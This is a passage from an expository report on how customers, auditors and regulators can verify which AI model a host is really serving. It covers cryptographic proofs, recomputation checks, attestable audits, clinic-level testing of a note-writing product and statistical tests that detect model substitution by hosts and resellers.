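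It is possible to check a huge calculation without redoing it. A test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows the basic idea. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a host claims that W times X equals Y, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare Yr with W(Xr), which takes about 3n² steps. If Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. When n is 4,096, the check takes about 1,400 times fewer steps than the multiplication. Freivalds' test requires the checker to see W, the model's weights. Zero-knowledge systems use related random tests on encoded data so that W can stay hidden.

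Producing a proof can take much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper also proposes a protocol that takes milliseconds for each step, but every proof reveals some of the model's weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a proof by model layer so that many machines can work on it at once, and reports a checking time of about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model.

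*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that zkLLM would need about six weeks to prove and check one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports that doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time for a small model only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Lim and Yong also proved twelve short requests together in 182 seconds, about 15 seconds each.

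Lim and Yong also divided the calculation of the largest model, Llama-2-70B, into 163 pieces. The host commits to every value that passes between the pieces before it learns which pieces the checker will pick. It then proves the first piece, the last and three random ones in between. This took 21 minutes on a machine with two terabytes of memory, and checking took 46 seconds. The 21 minutes do not include running the model in the special arithmetic that the proof requires, which took 97.4% of the total time, or about 13 hours, for a text of at most eight tokens.

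With only three of the 161 middle pieces checked, a host that faked any one of the 161 would have a 1.9% chance of being caught. Lim and Yong did not attempt a full proof at this size. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, a proof of all 47 pieces took 21 minutes. They also do not claim zero knowledge, because their proofs might reveal something about the weights. The 70-billion-weight run therefore shows that a partial proof is possible at that scale, but a complete proof that keeps the weights secret is still much further off.

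The checker also has to supply the random choice of pieces after the host has committed, and accept only one commitment per request. If the host can work out which pieces the checker will pick, it can fake a piece, see whether the fake would be checked, and try again. One such attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

Another weakness is that the proof covers a converted version of the model, so it does not show that the original, running on ordinary GPUs, wrote the answer a customer received. GPUs calculate with rounded decimals, but these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so Lim and Yong had to convert the models first. Their converted version of the 1.1-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original in about 85% of cases.

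Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the host keep its ordinary software. The host commits to an ideal, full-precision version of the model and records the scores the served model gave to possible next tokens. When an auditor picks a request, the host proves how far those scores were from the ideal ones. Rounding produces small, steady differences, while a different model or a coarser version produces larger or more scattered ones. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer. Because it asks for proofs on only a small random share of requests, the service slows by about 1% or less.

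The same method can catch a host that overcharges. Some companies bill for a model's hidden reasoning tokens, which customers cannot count. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the host cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot recognise the auditor. A host that substituted a model for only one small customer could easily stay below 10%.

### Recomputation

A checker that has the weights can run the request again, but it has to tell a real change from noise, because a rerun often gives a different answer even when the model is the same. Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total, and that order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different texts.

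TOPLOC checks a host's output by comparing numbers from inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding disturbs less than small ones, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token, and accepts the record if the values are close enough. Ong and colleagues tested four models, the largest with 70 billion weights. The method detected every substituted model and every altered system prompt with no false alarms, and added about a quarter of a millisecond per token. It was less reliable at distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit precision, and lowering precision is a likely way for a host to save money.

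*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in real use. The project trained a model with the help of computers run by people it had no reason to trust. Its checkers verified text up to 100 times faster than those computers generated it. Contributors were rewarded for valid batches and penalized for invalid ones. Since they did not know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to be honest in all of them.

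Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a host can still cheat TOPLOC by generating the answer with a cheaper model and then running the finished text once through the advertised model, which produces the right internal values. The record therefore shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not which model wrote it.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the random numbers from a seed, a starting number that produces the same sequence every time. A checker who knows the seed can therefore repeat the choice almost exactly. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures the gap

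(the checker's highest total) − (the checker's total for the token that the host returned).

The gap is zero when the host and the checker chose the same token, which happens more than 98% of the time with an honest host. Suppose the discharge letter contains "mg", with a total of 9.30, while the checker's first choice is "milligrams", at 9.31. Rounding easily explains a gap of 0.01. A gap of 3 would be suspicious, and many large gaps would be strong evidence of a different model or setting.

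In tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, Token-DiFR detected a version compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the checker pooled results from different types of GPU, the basic method could not reliably detect the smallest changes in the largest model. The host does no extra work, but it has to share the seed and explain how it picks tokens. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, can detect 4-bit compression from just two tokens and needs no shared seed, but the host must send a compressed record of the model's internal values. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR does not show which model generated the text.

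An integrator using an open model can try a simple form of Token-DiFR without the host's help. It requests answers with randomness switched off, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and compares them with its own run of the model. This can expose an honest mistake, such as badly formatted input, but a dishonest host could pass the check by serving the right model only for requests of this kind.

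With closed models, only the developer and those it gives access can recompute answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way around this, in which customers rerun parts of a computation inside protected hardware that prevents them from copying the weights. *EigenAI* (2026) describes software that removes the noise by producing exactly the same output each time on a fixed type of chip, so a checker can test whether two answers are identical without allowing any tolerance.

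### How many answers to check

Recomputing every answer would at least double the computing work for some hosts, but checking a small random sample is usually enough. Suppose that 5% of a host's answers come from a substitute and that the checker judges every answer correctly. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the substitute, so the chance that 60 checks all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Sixty checks therefore catch the host about 95% of the time, whether it answers ten thousand requests a day or a billion. If only 1% of answers came from the substitute, 60 checks would catch the host about 45% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 300.

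Real checks are less reliable. If 1% of honest answers failed, 60 checks on an entirely honest host would still produce at least one failure 45% of the time, so the checker should respond to a single failure with more checks before accusing anyone. A shortened discharge letter may also contain too few tokens for Token-DiFR to give a reliable result from that letter alone. Pooling many letters helps to detect a change that affects all of them, but a substitute model that produced 5% of the letters would shift the average only slightly.

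The methods differ in what they require and in how far researchers have tested them:

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | A host with protected chips, and their manufacturer | The host, which must produce the proofs | Someone with the weights; usually the host too, to share seeds or records |
| Largest model tested | 397 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) | 70 billion, with 5 of 163 pieces proved and no claim to zero knowledge (Lim and Yong) | 70 billion (Ong and colleagues); 30 billion for Token-DiFR |
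| Cost to the host | 1–3% of speed if well configured | Minutes or more per proof; about 1% of speed if only a few requests need one | A quarter of a millisecond per token for TOPLOC; none for Token-DiFR |
| What the buyer still trusts | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to attack | The proof system and the way its public parameters were set up | The checker, and its choice of answers to check |

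Of the three, only attestation is close to practical for a large closed model. Recomputation suits open models best, because many people can do the checking.

### Public logs and attestable audits

Hashes are less useful if a host can show different ones to different customers. A public log prevents this. Anyone can read it, and companies can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. If developers, hosts and evaluators all use the same log, a customer can look up the hash in a signed report and see which model it belongs to and who has tested that model.

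*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines such a log with protected hardware so that an auditor can test a model without the developer handing over its weights or the auditor handing over its test questions. Concern about handing over test questions kept ARC Prize from testing Fable 5.

In an attestable audit, the test runs in a protected area that neither the developer nor the auditor can look into. The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. A public program then starts in this area and creates an encryption key, and the chip signs a statement that the key belongs to that program. After checking the signature, the developer uses the key to encrypt the model's weights, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test questions. The program decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the overall result. The chip then signs a statement that ties the result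 to the hashes of the model and the test, and this statement goes into the public log.

Customers can later use the audited model on another protected machine, which will not start if the hash of the weights does not match the log. Each answer comes with a signed receipt that links it to the question, the model and the audit result. If a discharge letter contained a wrong dose, the hospital could show a regulator the receipt, and the host could not claim that a different model had written the letter.

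Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's protected servers, using a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and three standard tests. It processed 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. The prototype ran on general-purpose processors, which would have cost nearly half as much even without protection. The results on Blackwell suggest that protected GPUs would be far cheaper. So the prototype is better evidence that the procedure works than of what it would cost a developer now.

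Compression also creates a problem because compressed weights have a different hash from the originals. Schnabl and colleagues have the protected machine compress the model and sign a statement that one version came from the other. They suggest that an audit of the compressed version can then stand in for an audit of the full one. But the signed statement shows how the compressed version was made, and is little evidence that it behaves like the original. In their results, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, although part of the difference came from how much text each could take in.

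### What a matching hash leaves open

A valid signature or proof shows which computation ran, but not that the model is safe. The writing assistant is just as likely to invent a dosage on protected hardware, and the hospital would still receive a valid signature with the error. In the prototype audit, the compressed model generated toxic text in 2.4% of cases on one test. Attestation can show which model produced that score, but someone still has to choose the test and decide whether 2.4% is acceptable.

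However, the hospital can use attestation to check some of a company's conduct. If the software identified in the signed report is the only software that can read a patient's letter, and its public code keeps nothing after the session ends, then the host has no copy of the letter to train on. This is a stronger assurance than a promise in a contract, provided that the hardware is secure and someone competent has read the code.

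The hospital also needs a hash to compare with. Developers rarely tie their evaluations to the versions they serve, so even a perfectly attested service would often have a hash that appears in no published test. Developers could easily fix this by printing the hash of the tested weights in the system card. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so neither trade secrets nor security is a good reason to withhold it.

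A hash of the weights would still leave out much of what shapes an answer, including all three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. A host could also have the chip measure the system prompt, filters and routing rules, and publish only their hashes to keep the contents secret. But then every edit to a prompt would produce a new hash that did not match any evaluated version. The integrator's own software usually runs on other machines, which the host's signature does not cover.

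## The case for checking each use instead of the model

Even if a hospital knows exactly which weights its AI assistant is running, it still has to find out whether the assistant invents dosages. Some people therefore think buyers should focus on checking their intended use and worry less about what is inside the model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and patients trust surgeons even though nobody can inspect their thoughts.

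### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that studying a model's internal workings can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. But they consider it a fallacy to demand that nobody use a system for serious work until someone can explain those workings.

Konrad and colleagues argue mainly that AI performs unevenly even across similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which consultants did many tasks better and faster with AI. On one complex managerial task, however, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. A general permission for that model would have been too lenient for the managerial task, while a general ban would have ruled out the tasks where it helped. Konrad and colleagues would therefore permit a named organisation to use a model for a specific purpose. The same model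 might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for diagnosing patients on its own.

Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal numbers 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected them.

Societies license surgeons without a theory of how they think, relying on examinations, supervised practice, lawsuits and the power to withdraw a licence. The comparison is weaker for a hosted model because the host can replace it overnight under the same name, while a surgeon's skill changes slowly after she passes the examination. Oversight of AI therefore has to rely more on monitoring than oversight of surgeons does.

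The argument also applies only to demands to explain a model's internals, so a buyer could accept all of it and still want to know the version number and the test results.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which developers and regulators would report beside a model's capability scores. It has six components:

| Component | What an assessor asks |
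|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the permitted use? |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, by proof, by observation or through an institution such as a court? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and gradual changes after release? |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named person or organisation responsible? |
| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? |
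| Revocation readiness | Has someone decided in advance what would trigger withdrawal, and who would order it? |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

A use with five of the six components would average 83%, but it scores 0 and does not get permission. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule because each component deals with a different failure. Excellent test results don't help a person who cannot appeal a wrong decision, and careful monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to switch the system off. A score of 1 makes a use eligible for permission, but the responsible institution still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

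They also rate the rules in five fields as high, medium or low on each component. Medicine does well on permitted uses and outside checks but poorly on monitoring. They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of performance after release. They rate criminal justice low on four of the six components.

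All five fields have at least one low rating, so none would pass if "low" counts as 0. The standard is much stricter than current practice. Organisations under pressure to comply might write just enough about each component to claim a 1, and assessors would have to judge what "well documented" means. Konrad and colleagues call their ratings illustrative and do not test whether uses with a high score cause less harm.

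### Limited release before general release

In the economics preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make a related case for trying a product on a few people first. The textbook remedy for harm to third parties is a tax equal to the harm. They find that such taxes generally fail when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs.

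To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a product is worth 100 to each user and the developer can charge that much. The regulator thinks harm to other people is equally likely to be 20 or 220 per user. It therefore expects harm of 120, so it expects an immediate general release to lose 20 per user. The developer puts the chance of the higher figure at only 10%, so it expects harm of 40.

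If the regulator taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay 40 on a sale of 100 and releases the product to everyone. If the regulator charges its own estimate of the harm, 120, in advance, the developer loses 20 on each early user. It may still want a trial, because a good result would cut the tax to 20 and leave a profit of 80 on every later sale. The regulator gives a good result a 50% chance and so values that prospect at 40 per person, while the developer gives it a 90% chance and values it at 72.

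The developer therefore wants too large a trial. In one setting of the model, the best trial size rises with the square of the expected later gain, so the developer's trial would be (72/40)² = 3.24 times the size the regulator wants. A higher tax on more optimistic developers would correct this, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose two steps instead. The regulator first decides whether the product is safe enough for immediate general release. If it is not, the regulator limits the trial to the size its own beliefs justify. Developers at least as optimistic as the regulator want a trial of that size or larger, so they all run the largest trial allowed. After the trial, the regulator permits general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product, without ever having to learn what the developer believed.

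The policy depends most on harm showing up during the trial. In the model, a larger trial is more likely to produce a public result, and early harm equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. The second assumption fails if harm takes years to appear, because every trial would then make the product look safer than it is.

The release must also be reversible. Otherwise, a trial cannot inform a later decision, and the regulator can only permit or forbid the product based on what it already expects. For example, nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The product must also stay the same between the trial and the general release, because a silent update would leave the regulator approving a version that nobody had tried.

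Guerreiro and colleagues state that the trial in their model produces information neither side had before. They assume that developers honestly disagree with the regulator about the risk. They think liability for actual harm can work well where developers know much more than the regulator and disagreement is small. Their model is therefore a good argument for trials of poorly understood products, but it does not address a developer that hides a bad test result.

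### A clinic buys a note-writing product

Buyers can apply the same approach on a small scale. Suppose a clinic buys a product that listens to consultations and summarizes each one for the patient's record. The clinic does not know which model the product uses.

It has good reason to test the product. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products of this kind. They had one AI model search the resulting 565 notes for errors. The same model and a second one then reviewed the findings, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably dispute, and a third settled disagreements. Even so, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error. One product halved a dose of paracetamol. Two wrote up physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

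Before signing a contract, the clinic could assemble 100 of its own past consultations, with the patients' consent. The set should include telephone calls, patients with allergies, and cases where the doctor suggested a treatment and then changed her mind. Before seeing the product's note for each case, a doctor would write down what a correct note must contain. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* that clinicians took about 18 minutes to write each set of such criteria, so 100 cases would take about 30 hours.

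The clinic also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. In a sample of 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed again, the share with a confirmed error was 27.8% under their strict procedure. It was 96.5% when they told one of the same models to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A supplier's claim of "3% errors" therefore means little without the instructions given to the reviewers. The clinic can compare two products, or the same product in March and June, only if it judges them by the same standard.

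After the purchase, the clinic reruns the same 100 cases every week. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker of the note-writing product Hyperscribe, similarly tested seven versions of it on 823 cases. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% through four versions while engineers changed the instructions and data formats, then rose to about 95% when they moved to newer underlying models. A customer with a fixed test could have noticed a jump of that size without being told about the change, and could notice an equally large fall.

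Rerunning the cases is fairly cheap. Shah and colleagues spent about $3,600 on computing for each version, including scoring, or 44 cents per note. At that rate, the clinic's weekly test would cost $44, plus staff time to investigate failures. The clinic should send the test cases through the same connection as its real consultations, since the supplier might run different versions on different connections.

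A test of this size detects only large changes. If 10 notes in 100 normally fail, 30 failures in a week would be alarming, but 13 could easily be chance. The clinic would probably miss a decline as small as the 3% that Anthropic measured after its April instruction to Claude Code. Even a large decline would do some damage before the next test, because at 500 notes a week, the product would write about 250 notes on average in that time.

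Limiting what the product may do can prevent some errors. The clinic could let it draft notes but not order drugs, require a doctor to sign every note, and leave the examination section out of notes on telephone calls. It could also fill in the patient's name, sex and the date from its own records. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell from 31.3% to 24.8%, so filling in those fields might have kept about a fifth of the faulty notes free of errors. The doctor's signature is a less certain protection, because invented details often look plausible and the study did not measure how many a busy doctor would catch.

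The clinic should also keep the recording, the draft and the signed note, even though this means storing more sensitive data. If doctors suddenly start correcting more drafts, something has probably changed. These records also help explain single errors. One doctor reported that Hyperscribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient, and its makers traced the mistake to vague instructions for telling speakers apart. A clinic could provide the evidence for such an investigation but would need the supplier to find the cause.

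Finally, the clinic decides what failure rate would make it stop using the product, and keeps an alternative ready. The alternative could be a second supplier tested on the same cases, or enough staff time for doctors to write their own notes. A second supplier's product may make the same types of error. Fox and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven broad types, and for nine of them, at least two products made that type of error on the same consultation.

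Together, these steps protect the clinic against some risks much better than others:

| Risk | Likely to be caught? | By what |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations invented for telephone calls | Yes | Test before purchase; no examination section |
| A large fall in quality after an update | Yes, within about a week | Weekly test; doctors' corrections |
| A small fall in quality | Often not | A much larger test set might show it |
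| A wrong dose in one note in 1,000 | Usually not | The doctor who signs, if she notices |
| A missing allergy that causes harm a year later | Only if a test case or a doctor reveals the omission | Logs can help to explain it afterwards |
| The supplier training a model on patients' recordings | No | Needs a contract, an auditor or attested software |

The clinic would still score 0 on Verification Coverage if its patients had no way to challenge a note. In one test consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a product recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack, and the patient may be the only person able to spot the mistake.

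### Unannounced changes and rare harm

Critics object that a local test is no longer valid once the supplier changes the system without saying so. None of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested provided a version identifier, so they could label their results only by date. A clinic that had tested one of those products in June could not have known in August whether it was still using the same system.

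The usual reply is that a clinic that keeps testing doesn't need to be told about changes. Its tests can reveal a change whatever the cause, including one the developer hasn't noticed, such as the bug Anthropic introduced into Claude Code in March. Repeated tests and doctors' corrections can also pick up problems that start at the clinic, such as a faulty new microphone. This is an advantage over disclosure, but only for faults common enough to appear in the tests or obvious enough for a doctor to correct.

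Rare faults are much harder to find. If one note in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a test of 100 notes has a 1% chance of including one. The clinic writes 26,000 notes a year, so two or three would contain such an error, and each might look like an isolated slip. A thousand similar clinics would produce about 2,600 such errors a year, enough to show a pattern if they reported them to someone who compared them. Pooled reports would also help with delayed harm, which can appear long after a trial ends. They would help less with a fault that only a rare trigger sets off, since there might be no earlier cases to compare.

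Separate testing also repeats a lot of work. If each of those thousand clinics spent 30 hours preparing its own cases, they would spend 30,000 hours in total. Some of that separate work is worthwhile because clinics differ in their patients and working methods, but they could share many of the cases. If the supplier gave them a dated change log, they could also run their largest tests just after an update and use the small weekly test to look for unlogged changes.

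## Can outside queries show which model is answering?

A clinic that reruns the same 100 consultations every week can tell when its product has got worse, but not whether the supplier has swapped the model. Researchers have developed statistical tests for detecting such swaps. The tests require an ordinary account and a trustworthy set of answers for comparison, but no help from the host.

The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the advertised model. Language models choose words partly at random, so a single mismatch means little, and the tester has to compare how often each answer comes up. Cai and colleagues define the test formally. If x is a prompt and y an answer, the host is honest when

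P_actual(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x)

for all the prompts under test. The left side is the probability that the service gives answer y, and the right side is the probability that the advertised model does. Substitution means that the two differ for at least some prompts.

Such a test can go wrong by flagging an honest host or by passing a dishonest one. Testers usually fix the chance of a false alarm in advance, often at 5%, and then measure how often the test catches a real substitute, which statisticians call its power. Even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that many of the flagged services are honest. Suppose a regulator tests 100 services, ten of which use a substitute, with 5% false alarms and 80% power. On average, the test will flag eight of the ten and 4.5 of the 90 honest services, so more than a third of the services it flags will be honest.

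### How many queries a test needs

Suppose a tester has a set of questions on which the true model gives an unexpected answer 10% of the time and a cheap substitute does so 60% of the time. If the substitute answers every request, the tester can usually detect it with six questions. The substitute would give at least three unexpected answers 82% of the time, while the true model would do so less than 2% of the time.

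A more careful host would send only some requests to the substitute. If it sends one in ten, the rate of unexpected answers is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%,

and the tester has to tell 15% from 10%. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.15, the usual approximation for the number of queries is

n ≈ [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The figure 1.645 corresponds to 5% false alarms in a one-sided test, which looks only for too many unexpected answers, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. The result is about 250 queries. In 250 queries, an honest host would give about 25 unexpected answers and the cheating host 37 or 38, so the tester would set the threshold at about 33. Rarer substitution takes many more queries to detect, because halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number needed. A substitute that answers one request in 20 takes about 950 queries to detect,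 and one that answers one in 100 takes about 22,600.

All this assumes that the true model gives unexpected answers 10% of the time at every honest host, but hosts may legitimately add a system prompt or change a setting. If a harmless change raised the true model's rate to 15%, the same 250 queries would flag that honest host 80% of the time, and 1,000 queries would flag it almost every time. If the tester instead accepted any rate up to 15%, the host that replaces one answer in ten would usually pass too. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to solve this problem.

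### Model Equality Testing

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing in 2024. The tester asks both the service and the reference copy to continue short passages from Wikipedia, many times each, and counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. It then calculates

(average agreement between two reference answers) + (average agreement between two answers from the service) − 2 × (average agreement between one of each).

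If the same model wrote everything, mixed pairs agree about as often as same-source pairs, and the result is close to zero. Suppose same-source pairs agree at 12 positions out of 50 on average, and mixed pairs at 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups hundreds of times and recalculates the result each time. The test flags the service if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large.

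*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, and 11 differed from the reference. This was the first estimate of how often hosted models differ from what their names suggest. Different settings or software can also change a model's wording, so the result does not show that the 11 hosts cheated.

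### Near copies that the early tests missed

Cai and colleagues tried the equality test and several others against a host that wants to avoid detection. They focused on compressed versions of the advertised model, which cost less to run and behave almost the same.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. The models gave their family name and developer, but stated their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed even the family name they gave.

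In earlier work, programs that recognise a model's writing style told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained such programs to tell four models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% in compressed form. A host could also recognise the benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

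The equality test detected the compressed version of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, even when that version wrote every answer. It did better on larger models, but when the host used the compressed version for one answer in five and the genuine model for the rest, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues also tried switching off randomness and looking for identical text. Across 100 prompts, no answer from the commercial services exactly matched their own run of the same model.

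The strongest signal came from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Even compressing a model changes these numbers. But the tester needs the model's weights to calculate what the numbers should be, and the host has to disclose the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues examined, including Anthropic's, disclosed none.

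They concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined host and looked to attestation instead. This conclusion rests mainly on cases where the host serves a near copy of the model or substitutes another model for only some queries. A customer who pays for full precision and gets 8 bits has been overcharged, but the answers may be so similar that the customer hardly notices, which also makes the substitution hard to test for. It is much easier to detect a host that sells one company's large model and serves another's small one.

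### Obscure facts and wrong answers

A host can send suspected test questions to the genuine model, so later tests try to look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations and needs only one answer to each from the service. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model, then ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are under that model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any of the 101 ranks. Answers that cluster at one end across many prompts indicate that the service differs in some way from the local copy.

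Zhu and colleagues report that this method detects more substitutes than earlier ones for the same number of queries, including versions fine-tuned to be harmful. But the tester needs the weights and has to generate 10,000 answers locally for every 100 queries.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal, called a knowledge-boundary fingerprint. Most models know common facts, and a model asked about something very obscure gives a different answer each time. The fingerprint relies on questions between these extremes, where one model keeps giving the same answer while others do not. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the tester is only checking whether the service makes the same mistakes as the reference.

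To build a fingerprint, the tester has the reference model propose obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions it answers consistently under several settings. The tester then repeats these questions to measure how often the model departs from its recorded answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4.3% of the time across 681 questions. Finally, the tester asks the service the same questions and applies a one-sided test like the one in the example. To be cautious, the test compares the service's error rate with a statistical upper limit on the reference model's error rate.

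Fang and colleagues tested this fingerprinting method on 16 commercial models. It caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price class and flagged none of the 16 genuine services. When they varied the system prompt, randomness setting and background documents for five of the models, the method produced no false alarms in 30 trials, while Model Equality Testing produced 29. Auditing GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once its fingerprint exists.

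Partial substitution is harder to catch. In simulations with eight pairs of models, a two-round version of the test caught 95% of cheating hosts that rerouted 15% of requests, but only for the easiest pair. To be caught at the same rate, hosts using other cheap substitutes had to reroute up to 34% of requests, and hosts using substitutes of similar quality had to reroute between 22% and 55%. The simulated hosts also chose which requests to reroute at random. A real host could be selective, for example by rerouting only long requests and using the advertised model for anything that looked like a test question.

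### Unofficial resellers

Fang and colleagues also tested real resellers, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. They tested 28 endpoints, each one model at one reseller, and seven gave answers inconsistent with the official service. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. One, sold as Claude Opus 4.6, departed from the expected answers 47.9% of the time, a rate that changed settings could hardly explain.

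Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low price and a higher one. The test flagged the low-priced version on five of them and the higher-priced version on one. This adds to the suspicion that some resellers saved money by substituting a cheaper model, but Fang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Wang and colleagues report that *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of "shadow" APIs that resell models unofficially, surveyed 17 such services and checked the identity of 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three companies. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) failed the check. In one case, customers who asked for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

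Some of the eleven may have been honest. The study relied mainly on LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. When Fang and colleagues tested LLMmap on 16 genuine services, it wrongly flagged five. Three companies are also too few to estimate how common fraud is among resellers. The results are also weak evidence about hosts such as Azure, which have contracts with the developer and more to lose.

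### Hidden instructions and false alarms

Wang and colleagues looked for a signal that hidden instructions would not change. Many models can call tools, such as a calendar or an email program, and each model prefers certain tools even when several would do the same job. For example, the tester might ask for a meeting on Thursday and offer four equivalent calendar tools with different names. The tester makes 50 tries in each of 20 situations, then compares how often the service and the reference chose each tool. These 1,000 queries cost less than a dollar.

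The AgentProv method told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Wang and colleagues then added system prompts to five models without changing the weights, so any flag would be a false alarm. In 15 trials, Model Equality Testing raised ten false alarms, the rank-based test raised eight and AgentProv raised one. A system prompt of a single space made Model Equality Testing flag three of the five models.

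They also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many hosts. Hosts report how many input tokens they process, so customers can compare that number with their own count of the tokens they sent. For five of the nine endpoints, the reported number was higher, which suggests that the host had added hidden text. The equality test flagged all five, while AgentProv flagged only the one with the largest excess, 25 tokens.

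Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older test wrongly flags hidden instructions as substitution. That is plausible, but three of the five endpoints had only about one extra token, too few for much of an instruction. The equality test also flagged three of the four endpoints with no extra tokens. Nobody outside the hosts knows which models were running, so the results from these nine endpoints cannot establish which test was right.

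A host can also easily evade AgentProv by mixing models. A simulated host that sold GPT-4o but answered half of the requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini passed the check. Wang and colleagues point out that such a host must still pay for the genuine model on many requests, but replacing half of them could save a lot of money.

### Looking for individual odd answers

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *API-TAIL* that changing a setting slightly affects all of a host's answers, while occasionally substituting another model makes a few answers very strange. Their test, which the company TokenRhythm published in October, removes the general shift and counts the strange answers that remain.

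For each token, the tester uses the model's weights to calculate how surprising it was and how much surprise the model would expect at that point. The score of an answer is

z = (total surprise − total expected surprise) / (standard deviation of the total).

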